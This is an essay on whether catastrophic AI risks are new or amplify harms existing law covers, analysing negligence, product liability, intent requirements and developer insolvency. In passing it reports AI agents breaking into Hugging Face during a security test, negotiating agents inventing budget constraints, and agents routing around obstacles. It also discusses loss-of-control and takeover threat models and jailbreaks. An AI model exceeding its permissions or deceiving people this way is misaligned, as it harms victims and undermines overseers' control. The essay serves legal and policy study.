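# Which Catastrophic AI Risks Are New, and Which Enlarge Harms the Law Already Covers

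## What makes an AI risk new in the eyes of the law

A catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI helps cause an event that kills very many people, does national or global damage, or permanently removes human control over the future. Researchers set different thresholds for catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 and set the threshold at about a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or an intangible loss on that scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples. The experts in the 2026 survey gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe within five years, assuming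 no extra precautions. These estimates are averages of expert opinion, not observed frequencies.

Some catastrophes involving AI would already be crimes under existing law. Someone who kills people by deliberately spreading a deadly germ commits murder, even if they learned to grow it from an AI. In other cases, it is hard to identify a criminal, a crime or even a victim who could go to court. If AI only makes an existing crime easier to commit, a government can respond with more investigators and heavier penalties. That response won't work if AI removes something the law depends on, such as a person who intended the harm, because there will be nobody to charge.

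Four threat models show the range of risks. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps and with what result. In the biological weapons model, a person or group uses AI to help choose, make or spread a pathogen, then releases it. The deaths follow from a deliberate human act, and the AI provides help that a textbook or a hired specialist might have provided. In the persuasion model, a government, a party or a fraudster uses AI to deceive or pressure very large numbers of people, tailoring the message to each reader if need be. The result could be a stolen election, a panic, or a public that no longer knows which reports to believe.

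Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways their developers and users do not intend, and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. It can happen without anyone wanting it. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Concentration of power, the last of the four, begins when a small group uses AI for work that once required the cooperation of many soldiers, officials or employees. The group gains power that courts, voters and competitors can no longer check, perhaps without taking an obviously illegal step. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act does not include concentration of power among its systemic risks. Chin notes that it lists four: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

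Governments have three broad legal tools against such dangers. Harm-based law holds a person or company responsible, under civil or criminal law, for an injury or a wrongful act. It includes murder trials and lawsuits for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care that causes a foreseeable injury. A conduct-based rule forbids or penalises specified acts whatever tool the offender uses, so extortion is the same offence by letter, telephone or software. Many crimes fit both descriptions, though a conduct-based rule can also apply before anyone is hurt, as the law of attempted murder does. Advance regulation imposes duties before any harm occurs, such as testing, licensing, reporting or audits. American aviation is a strict example. A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, according to *Open Problems in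 Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

### Three meanings of "new"

People who call an AI risk new may mean any of three things. The first is a new kind of injury, one for which no court has awarded damages and no legislature has set a penalty. The permanent loss of human control over the future is the clearest candidate, since it is hard to say who would bring the claim or in which court.

People may instead call a risk new because it causes a known injury in a new way. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) gives an example. The television host Stephen Colbert created a Twitter account that automatically put the names of Fox News personalities into film reviews, and one result implied that a news anchor had taken communion drunk. Readers who knew the joke took it as satire. If a person had written the same sentence in earnest, it could have been defamation, which is a very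 old injury. The case is unusual because a program composed the statement and nobody chose it.

Calling an AI risk new may also mean that it causes a known injury on a larger scale, such as a fraud that reaches a million people instead of a thousand. Larger scale mostly makes enforcement and compensation harder. A new way of causing injury makes it harder to establish who is responsible and what they knew or intended, and a new kind of injury leaves it unclear whether anyone has a claim.

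The experts' categories nearly match this division. Saeri and colleagues put a harm under "weapons and cyberattacks" if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under "dangerous capabilities" if it could come about through misuse, accident or a system with the wrong goals. They admit that an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The overlap matters little for ranking risks, but a prosecutor has to know which of the two happened.

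### Marginal risk, a measure of amplification

Amplification means that AI makes a known harm easier to cause, more frequent or larger, while the kinds of wrongdoer, wrong and victim stay the same. Showing that an AI can help with a crime doesn't show how much it helps, so measuring amplification requires a comparison. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for assessing marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools such as a search engine. The paper is about models with open weights, meaning that the developer publishes their learned parameters. Anyone can then run and change these models, and nobody can recall them. The framework also works for other models. For example, an AI that recites facts about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

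An analyst who follows Kapoor and colleagues' method names the threat and the likely attacker, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model. The analyst then gives evidence of what the model adds, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own trial runs, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, where attackers and defenders had both used such tools for years, but considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because a model tuned for the purpose lets someone with no skill produce them. The judgement on software flaws dates from February 2024 and is now out of date. By December 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treated cyber offence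 as a field in which AI was already raising the level of risk.

That later work also turns the comparison into arithmetic. For deliberate misuse it breaks the yearly risk into four factors:

risk = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To find the marginal risk, the analyst estimates the product of the four factors with AI and subtracts the product without it. In an invented example, a hundred criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million, so the yearly loss is $100 million. AI then increases three of the four factors without changing any of them in kind. It draws in another fifty groups, doubles the number of attempts each group makes, and raises the success rate to 3%. The yearly loss is now $450 million, so the marginal risk is $350 million.

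The difference should be measured in absolute terms because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes, 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

Marginal risk leaves out a good deal, including harms that have no pre-AI baseline. Kapoor and colleagues set aside scenarios of AI takeover, and they say their framework cannot account for dangers nobody has yet thought of and does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends the measure for risks that AI worsens, such as cyberattacks, rather than risks that AI creates, such as a rogue system. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* likewise notes that loss of control has no baseline. If the baseline is treated as zero, marginal risk is the same as total risk.

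The choice of baseline can also hide a rising danger. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk their models add relative to competitors' models. Suppose that each new release adds 5% to the risk left by the one before. After twenty releases, the total risk is more than two and a half times its original level, though no single increase looked alarming. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. A fixed baseline from before modern AI, one of the two options compared in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, would make the growth visible, and so would an absolute ceiling like the one in aviation. However, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*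 (2026), most evaluations of open-weight models still do not compare them systematically with any baseline.

Marginal risk measures how much harm an AI adds but does not identify who is legally responsible for it. An AI that helps a thousand swindlers and an AI that swindles people on its own initiative could add the same amount to yearly fraud losses, but only in the first case would there be a thousand people to prosecute.

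### The law of the horse

Lawyers once argued over whether the internet needed its own law. Easterbrook (1996), a federal appeals judge, was sceptical. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, he told a conference on the law of cyberspace that its subject made no more sense than a "law of the horse". Courts hear many cases about people selling horses, racing them, treating them for illness and being kicked by them. A student who read only those cases would learn little about sales or injuries, because the rules come from contract and tort law and apply equally to other things. He advised lawyers to get the general rules right and then apply them to computers, especially since lawyers' predictions about technology tend to be wrong. His view of cheap digital copying was very close to the idea of amplification. He wrote that if violations become more attractive, the state may need more prosecutors,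 but "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance".

The best-known reply, *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999), pointed out that legal rules rest on facts that legislators take for granted. A ban on selling pornography to children works in a shop because the shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, even one in disguise. A website in 1999 received only a request for a page, and all requests looked alike. The ban and public opinion were the same online, but the seller could no longer see who was a child. Lessig counted four constraints on what people do: law, social norms, prices and "architecture", meaning the physical or technical setting, which online consists of code. A legislature facing such a failure can therefore change the rule, or it can change the setting so that the rule works again, for example by encouraging browsers that signal that the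 user is a minor.

Lessig's discussion of junk email exposes the weakest point in Easterbrook's argument. A list of ten million addresses cost about $100, so a sender could profit even if very few people replied. Only the cost had changed, yet Lessig thought the nuisance called for a law, perhaps one requiring senders to label such messages. A large enough fall in cost may therefore call for a change in the rules, though the change he suggested was modest and of a kind that legislatures make every year.

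Calo extended the dispute to robots, and through them to AI. He calls a technology legally "exceptional" when its arrival in ordinary life requires systematic change to laws or institutions to preserve, or if necessary replace, an existing balance of values. Railways qualify because they hastened the spread of negligence as the usual measure of liability, and radio because it led to its own federal commission. Calo expected robots to qualify too because of "emergence", his term for behaviour, often useful, that nobody specified in advance. Most serious crimes require a mental state, or *mens rea*, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness, and negligence requires a foreseeable injury. If a machine hurts someone in a way nobody foresaw, neither requirement may be met, and the court may have a victim but no perpetrator. Calo suggested, as one possible remedy, a new minor offence of putting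 into use a machine capable of a specific harm, where that harm then occurs.

Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, accepted most of the problems Calo identified but rejected the idea that they come from "essential qualities" of robots. Unpredictable behaviour interests lawyers, he argued, only because existing doctrine handles it badly. The law is already well prepared for a person who programs a robot to hurt someone, but it has difficulty with injuries that nobody planned, caused by software that many different people wrote. Balkin seems right that novelty depends on both the technology and the existing law. The same property of AI can therefore defeat one legal rule and leave another untouched.

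Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe an ongoing split between people who want entirely new laws and institutions for general-purpose AI and people who would adapt existing ones. They would rather regulate uses and effects than models. One model can write children's stories and screen job applicants, and the features that regulators can easily measure, such as the computing power used in training, are often poor guides to the harm in any particular use.

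### Six questions and three verdicts

It is more useful to take one harm at a time and check which of the conditions harm-based law needs are missing than to argue about whether AI as a whole is exceptional.

1. Is there a legal person who acted? A legal person is a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can bear legal duties. An AI system is not one.
2. Was the act forbidden or careless?
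3. Was the required mental state present? Many crimes require intention, knowledge or recklessness. Negligence uses an objective standard, which is how a reasonable person would have acted, whatever the defendant intended. Strict liability, responsibility for a harm even when the defendant took reasonable care, requires neither.
4. Can anyone prove causation, meaning that this act led to this harm?
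5. Is there an injured party, or a public right that the state can defend on everyone's behalf?
6. Does a remedy or a threat of punishment still work?

A risk is *amplified* if the answers are the same as they would be without AI. It is *strained* if an answer fails but ordinary legal change can repair it. It is *new* if a property of AI causes a failure that such change cannot repair. Ordinary legal change means the routine work of courts and legislatures within harm-based law: widening a definition, forbidding one more act, accepting recklessness where a statute used to require intention, shifting the burden of proof, or paying for more prosecutors. It excludes testing and licensing duties, because the question is whether law that applies only after a wrong or an injury still works. Lessig's age check would count as strained, because the rule failed but a legislature had ways to repair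 it.

This sorting is a working tool for comparing the four threat models. No court or statute uses it, and none of the writers above proposed it. How a risk is classified can change as the law and the technology change. The categories also do not rank risks by size, and an amplified risk may kill far more people than a new one. Even where the law gives the same answers as it would without AI, those answers can still be bad.

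### An extortionist in a hospital's computers

Suppose a man decides to extort money from a hospital. He uses an AI system to find a flaw in the hospital's remote-login software, write the code that exploits it and draft the ransom note. He copies the patient records, locks the computers and threatens to publish the records unless the hospital pays. Surgeons cancel operations, and ambulances go to other hospitals.

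The man who chose the target and gave the instructions is plainly a legal person, and the AI was his tool, which makes this a version of Balkin's easy case. His act was also forbidden. The main US federal computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers both unauthorised access and threats to damage computers or expose their data for the purpose of extortion, regardless of who or what wrote the code. A 2013 EU directive similarly requires member states to criminalise illegal access to computer systems and serious interference with them.

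Patients could also sue the hospital for negligence if it had left a known flaw open for months. AI affects that claim, because a reasonable hospital must patch its systems faster once attackers can find flaws faster. But the objective standard of care already takes account of circumstances, so no legislature has to amend it.

His state of mind is hardly in doubt, since he wrote, or at least sent, a demand for money. He need not understand the code any more than a poisoner needs to understand chemistry. A guilty state of mind would be much harder to establish if an AI agent, a system that pursues a task through many actions of its own, had broken in without anyone telling it to.

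To prove causation, investigators would rely, as they do now, on server logs, payment trails and the contents of the attacker's laptop, which might include his conversations with the AI. It would be harder to prove that the attack caused a death. If a patient died in an ambulance on the way to a more distant hospital, the prosecutor would have to show that the patient would have lived had the computers been working, which is hard after any attack on a hospital, with or without AI. The injured parties are the hospital, which has lost money, and the patients, who have lost privacy and perhaps their health. The state can also prosecute on the public's behalf.

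The remaining issue is the legal remedy, which is poor. The man may live in a country that will not hand him over, and he may have hidden his identity well. He is also probably judgment-proof, meaning that he could not pay all that a court would award and so has no reason to fear the part he cannot pay. All of this was true of extortionists before they had AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much AI adds to the risk from different types of cyberattack by comparing each type with little or no use of AI to the same type with it. Even if AI added a great deal, the risk would still be classed as "amplified".

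A rise in the number of attacks could eventually change that last answer. Suppose that prosecutors can convict fifty such extortionists a year, each for a single attack, and that attacks rise from 1,000 to 10,000 a year. The chance that a given attack ends in a conviction falls from one in twenty to one in two hundred. For an offender who weighs a ten-year sentence by its likelihood, the expected punishment drops from six months to about eighteen days, even though the statute hasn't changed. The remedy is then strained, and the solution is more prosecutors, as Easterbrook prescribed for cheap copying. Restoring the original conviction rate would take ten times as many.

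## How existing law reaches harm done with AI

The hospital extortion supports the view that existing law is enough, because a person chose the crime and the statute against it applies whatever tool he used. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, applied this argument to AI harms generally. He wrote that a murderer is guilty whatever the weapon, and that lawmakers have no separate rules for making hammers just because people sometimes hit each other with them. The laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade practices likewise contain no exception for AI. Perault concluded that the state should punish harmful uses of AI, not regulate its development, and should give prosecutors the training and money to bring such cases.

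He was writing for a16z (Andreessen Horowitz), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and could lose money if rules on development slow those startups down. Part of his case is openly commercial, since he argues that a large company can put dozens of lawyers on a compliance problem and a startup can't. His legal argument doesn't depend on that interest. A ban on fraud applies to the person who chose to commit it, whereas a duty to assess every model for possible misuse falls mostly on people who will never defraud anyone.

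The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also led the work on marginal risk, reach a similar position by another route in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that whether a capability does harm depends on context that the model usually lacks. A scammer trying to get an employee's password might ask a model to summarise her public posts and draft her a friendly email, and a marketing department might ask for the same things. They would therefore put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training, and for biological weapons, in screening the people who order materials. They support regulators' emphasis on how AI is used, with exceptions such as transparency rules for developers.

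Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. They mean that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. They reason that an organisation would try a system on minor tasks first, and that a robot that stole paperclips to save time would never be given important ones. But trials can themselves do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. California has sued OpenAI over the break-in, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in November.

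The pair defended their position again, with more concessions, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. They accept that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and that limiting access to the best models might help in the short run. They still prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. They also admit that the US government is bad at the ordinary lawmaking and coordination that resilience requires. Perault's proposal has the same weakness, since a law against harmful use deters few people if no agency has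 the staff to enforce it.

The firm has since shifted its position slightly. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* has nine "pillars", and the first is still to punish harmful uses. The third is to protect against catastrophic cyber and national security risks. As one option, it suggests a federal office to test models for their usefulness in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and for their ability to evade human control. Hammer makers face no comparable testing, although a16z does not ask that a model pass the tests before release. The roadmap is less convincing on cyberattacks. It says AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" because it helps attackers and defenders alike, but equal help can still leave a hospital worse off if it runs old software and has nobody to install the new defences. Punishing harmful uses also does not answer Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's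 objection that some dangers arise before a system has any users.

In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, a16z also asks for changes to existing law. Courts would presume that users are liable for what their prompts produce, unless the developer was clearly responsible. Legislatures would consider capping damages and barring claims filed too long after a product's release, and each defendant would pay only for its own share of the fault. These changes would mostly reduce what developers could owe. Overall, the firm considers existing law about right for people who misuse AI but somewhat too strict on the companies that build it.

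### Negligence and the price of a precaution

Developers' current legal duties come mainly from tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for injuries. Everyone has a duty to take reasonable care towards people their activities foreseeably put at risk. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, points out that this duty already exposes frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to considerable liability for negligence.

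How much care is reasonable? Judge Learned Hand gave a famous answer in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank with nobody aboard to look after it. On his account, a person is negligent who omits a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss.

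Suppose a company sells an AI agent that controls chemical dosing at water treatment plants. Each year there is a one in 200 chance that the agent will poison a town's supply, causing $800 million in harm, so the expected loss is $4 million a year. The company could make the agent wait for an engineer's approval before any unusual dose, which would cost $1.5 million a year in wages and delays. If that step would prevent three-quarters of the accidents, it would reduce the expected loss by $3 million a year, and a company that leaves it out is negligent. If it would prevent only a quarter, it would reduce the expected loss by $1 million, and the company may leave it out. P in the Hand formula therefore has to mean the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of an accident.

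Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, notes that scholars dispute this formula for negligence, and he expects AI companies to exploit it by arguing that benefits such as a cure for cancer outweigh the damage. But B covers only the burden of the missing precaution, including any usefulness it would take away, and not the value of the whole product. A cure for cancer would excuse the missing approval step only if that step would have prevented the cure.

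In principle, the formula also covers catastrophes, whether or not the company could pay for one. A 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a trillion-dollar loss justifies spending up to $10 million a year to remove it. But a claimant has to persuade a court of a probability that nobody has measured. If the defendant's expert estimates the chance at 1 in 10 million, the justified spending falls to $100,000 a year.

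When courts cannot calculate whether a precaution was justified, they often look at what others in the trade do. American law treats industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few owners supplied them. English law gives professionals more protection. They can usually escape liability by following a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts, provided, as Krook explains, that the practice stands up to logical scrutiny. In its roadmap, a16z wants judges to consider safeguards that match best practice for a company's industry and size. Size is a questionable criterion, because a dangerous model can do as much damage when a small company releases it.

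The other difficulty is foreseeability, which concerned Calo because machines can behave in ways nobody specified. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the defendant generally needs to have been able to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. A company that gives an agent control of a town's water supply can foresee poisoning even if it could not have guessed which command would cause it.

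### Liability for products and dangerous activities

A claimant can also sue over the product itself, on the ground that either its design or its warnings were defective. Under the usual American test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. This test is close to Hand's comparison, but the court examines the product and needs to know less about what particular engineers did.

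Software companies have long argued that they sell information, which is not a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court accepted that argument from the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia, after two readers relied on the book and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, describes how courts have begun to treat AI differently. Its main example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let the product claims proceed because they concerned the chatbot's design, including its missing safeguards, more than what it had said. The court ruled before trial, so it decided only that such a claim can go ahead.

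European law is clearer on this point. A 2024 product liability directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts presume causation in some AI cases, but later withdrew it.

American law imposes strict liability for a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, of which blasting with dynamite is the standard example. An activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Training a frontier model might meet the first condition, though a judge would have to decide that without the accident records that exist for dynamite. Whether it meets the second depends on how the activity is defined, because using AI is common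 but only a handful of companies train frontier models.

A careful developer could still cause a disaster, and its victims would get nothing under negligence law, which requires proof that the developer was negligent. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which summarises a law review article, identifies this requirement as one of two main shortcomings of current law.

The law on animals offers another model, because animals also act for themselves and cannot be sued. A tiger's keeper is liable for any harm it does. Krook suggests adapting the UK's Animals Act 1971 so that the user becomes the "keeper" of an AI agent and is strictly liable if the agent was known to be dangerous. He concedes that this would not help the first person harmed by an agent that had always behaved well until then. Gervais and Nay point out that an AI system, unlike a tiger, is designed, which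 helps claimants because a court can examine the choice of its objectives and architecture.

### The employer's rule

Under the rule of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), an employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Gervais and Nay would extend the rule to AI agents. An agent's instructions would serve as its job description, so a company that told its agent to get the best terms available would be liable for wrongs the agent committed in trying to get them.

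In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, two AI agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. A human salesman who lied in this way could make his employer liable for misrepresentation.

The rule must be extended somewhat to cover software, because it assumes an employee who is a legal person and has committed a wrong. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, offer a principle for extending it: people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI. Air Canada tried to do this after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he sought the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument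 and awarded him about $812, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill AB 316 (2025).

### When nobody intended the harm

Some civil claims require a state of mind. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that whoever published the statement knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Suppose that someone asks a chatbot to list a senator's crimes and it invents several, with dates. The program has no state of mind for a court to examine, and its developers don't know about the conversation. The actual malice rule, which exists to protect honest human speakers, then completely protects the company.

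Ayres and Balkin propose two ways to apply laws that require a particular state of mind to AI, both of which the law already uses elsewhere. First, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Tort law treats people as intending an injury if they know their actions are substantially certain to cause it. Second, where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human actor, courts would apply an objective standard and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably. A company that used AI to manage clients' money would still owe them the highest standard of care, as a human trustee does.

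They justify this by arguing that the law considers people's actual states of mind largely to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had some understanding of their threatening character, because people who fear being punished for an honest mistake may not say things they have a right to say. A program has no liberty to lose and does not censor itself out of fear.

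That is true of programs, but less true of the companies that run them. A developer facing thousands of defamation claims might well stop its chatbot from discussing politicians' conduct, and readers would lose accurate answers along with the false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't excuse a malicious liar just because his audience wanted to listen. But their standard would also apply to companies that were merely careless, and American law protects careless newspapers from politicians' defamation suits partly for the sake of readers.

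The two repairs would give each company in the supply chain duties that match its role. A developer would have to choose training data carefully, test for false accusations, install filters and warn users. A user who published a chatbot's claims would have to check them first. Claimants could still lose. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely described him as an accused embezzler, but a Georgia judge ruled for the company in 2025, finding, among other things, no evidence of negligence.

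Legislators can also change the law themselves. Ayres and Balkin cite a Senate bill from December 2023 that would have removed the need to prove a guilty state of mind when an AI's actions violate securities law, unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

### Crimes that require knowledge or purpose

Criminal law is a harder case, because punishment expresses blame as well as imposing a burden. Ayres and Balkin list it among the fields with this problem, but they work out solutions only for defamation and copyright.

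A trader might tell an AI agent to increase profits, and the agent might spread false rumours to move a share price. Fraud requires an intention to deceive. Attributing that intention to the agent achieves little, since no court can imprison it, and attributing it to the trader would convict him of a purpose he never had. An objective standard would be no better, because it would convict him of fraud for being careless.

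The Supreme Court rejected a similar approach in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). A man had collected spent bomb casings on an Air Force range, thinking they had been abandoned, and sold them for scrap. The trial judge thought that deliberately taking the casings was enough for a conviction, but the Court required proof of criminal intent.

A knowledge requirement also protects people who publish things that others might misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a bill by Senator Dianne Feinstein would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. It therefore does not cover a chemistry teacher with a website, and presumably would not cover the developer of a general-purpose model who knows only that someone will misuse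 it.

Gervais and Nay think courts have more freedom than this suggests, because courts have always inferred intent from conduct rather than from direct knowledge of what went on in someone's head. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing to them the intent or knowledge of their employees. Gervais and Nay would decide whether to treat an AI's conduct as intentional by considering how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where it operates. The same conduct could count as intentional for a tort claim but not for a crime.

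To test persistence, Gervais and Nay had an agent build a web server with a login system in a test environment that withheld software, blocked ports and corrupted files. In fifty runs the agent kept changing tactics and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. Fifty runs of one programming task are weak evidence of how agents behave in a bank or a hospital. Gervais and Nay conclude only that companies can no longer plausibly claim to be surprised when an agent finds its own way around an obstacle.

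That conclusion matters for recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company that saw its agent break into other people's computers during testing and released it anyway could be reckless without wanting anyone to suffer. Refusing to run the tests would not protect it, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Gervais and Nay also suggest endangerment offences, which punish the creation of a serious risk even if nobody gets hurt. Legislatures already pass such laws, so to that extent the gap in criminal law is *strained* rather than *new*. The gap remains when a company tested diligently and found nothing. Gervais and Nay call criminal law the "least tractable" field for AI harm and would keep it as a backstop.

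Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use the AI's behaviour differently, as evidence about the humans behind it. They take a system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the care its makers took. Safety features are a sound proxy for care, since somebody decided whether to include them. Goal pursuit is a less reliable proxy for intent, because it fails in the cases where courts most need help. If training has produced a goal that the developer never wanted, the system's pursuit of it is not evidence of what the developer intended.

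Krook argues that some crimes should not require proof of intent. Writing mainly about UK law, he imagines an AI agent that uses online job platforms to hire people for separate parts of a crime. The workers need not know the whole plan. He considers whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker would each be criminally liable in five scenarios. Of the twenty outcomes, he finds that the party is clearly guilty in one and is not liable in nine, while the other ten depend on what the party knew, intended or neglected.

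The gap is smaller than the count suggests. At least four of the nine are the AI agent itself, which no court could convict anyway, and a crime can still be punished when some of the people connected to it are innocent. The troubling scenarios are those where the user can't be traced or gave a lawful instruction, and no one else knew what was happening.

For these cases Krook proposes strict liability offences. Users and hired workers would commit one by taking risks that have become common knowledge. Developers would commit one by releasing systems that endanger society as a whole, much as a chemical company can be guilty of polluting a river by accident. American law has comparable offences. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, without requiring proof that he had meant to break the law. He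 was fined $250. Such offences are easier to accept when the penalties are small, but a small penalty would not deter a frontier developer, and a long prison sentence would raise the objection in *Morissette* again.

Krook also admits that developers still cannot prevent every jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), so a strict liability offence might punish them for failing to do the impossible. His proposal to criminalise knowingly bypassing those safeguards fits criminal law better because it requires a guilty mind, though he acknowledges it could also apply to people who bypass them for research.

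### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Air Canada's argument would fail in California as a matter of law. The ban applies to civil actions, according to the California State Assembly's summary of the amended bill (2025), so it does not address the missing mental state in criminal cases.

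The bill was a precaution, since the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with such a defence. It does not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove, and the committee stressed that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, nevertheless feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved.

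The final text meets that objection by leaving other defences open. A defendant may still offer evidence about causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault, such as a user who disabled a safeguard. The exception for foreseeability could matter a great deal, because a developer whose agent poisons a town's water can no longer argue that the agent acted on its own, but can still call an expert to testify that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do.

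## Losses too large for anyone to pay

A victim who proves every element of a claim can still collect only what the defendant has. The hospital extortionist was judgment-proof because he had little money. Frontier developers are wealthy, but some feared AI catastrophes would cost far more than they have. The shortfall would leave victims without full compensation and gives developers less reason to be careful.

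Liability deters a company by making it expect a bill. If the company could always pay in full, the bill it expected would match the harm it risked, and it would take every precaution that cost less than the harm avoided. Bankruptcy breaks that match, because a company cannot lose more than it owns:

expected payment = P × min(L, A)

P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss, as in Learned Hand's formula. A is the most the company can pay, and min(L, A) is the smaller of L and A.

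Suppose a developer has $300 billion in assets and its next model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. A $2 billion precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%, reducing society's expected loss from $100 billion to $50 billion. The precaution is therefore worth 25 times its price to society. But the developer can't pay more than its $300 billion in assets, so its own expected payment would fall only from $3 billion to $1.5 billion. The developer declines the precaution because it would cost shareholders more than it saves them.

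Under Hand's test the developer is plainly negligent, and a court would say so. But the company can pay no more in damages than its assets, so taking the precaution would save it money only if those assets exceeded $400 billion. It has even less financial reason to limit the size of a disaster. Reducing the loss from $10 trillion to $1 trillion would save the developer nothing, since either would bankrupt it.

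The formula assumes a company that cares only about money, but real executives may also fear prison, disgrace or the deaths themselves. Still, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the effect. One of them, on oil and gas drilling, found that compulsory insurance can help.

Trout also asked which AI companies could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one customer. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but several of the startups probably could not in mid-2025. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concluded that the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders distort the industry's decisions more than limited assets do. That conclusion depends heavily on the $20 billion figure. A post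 on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) instead considers COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no company could pay for a disaster of that size.

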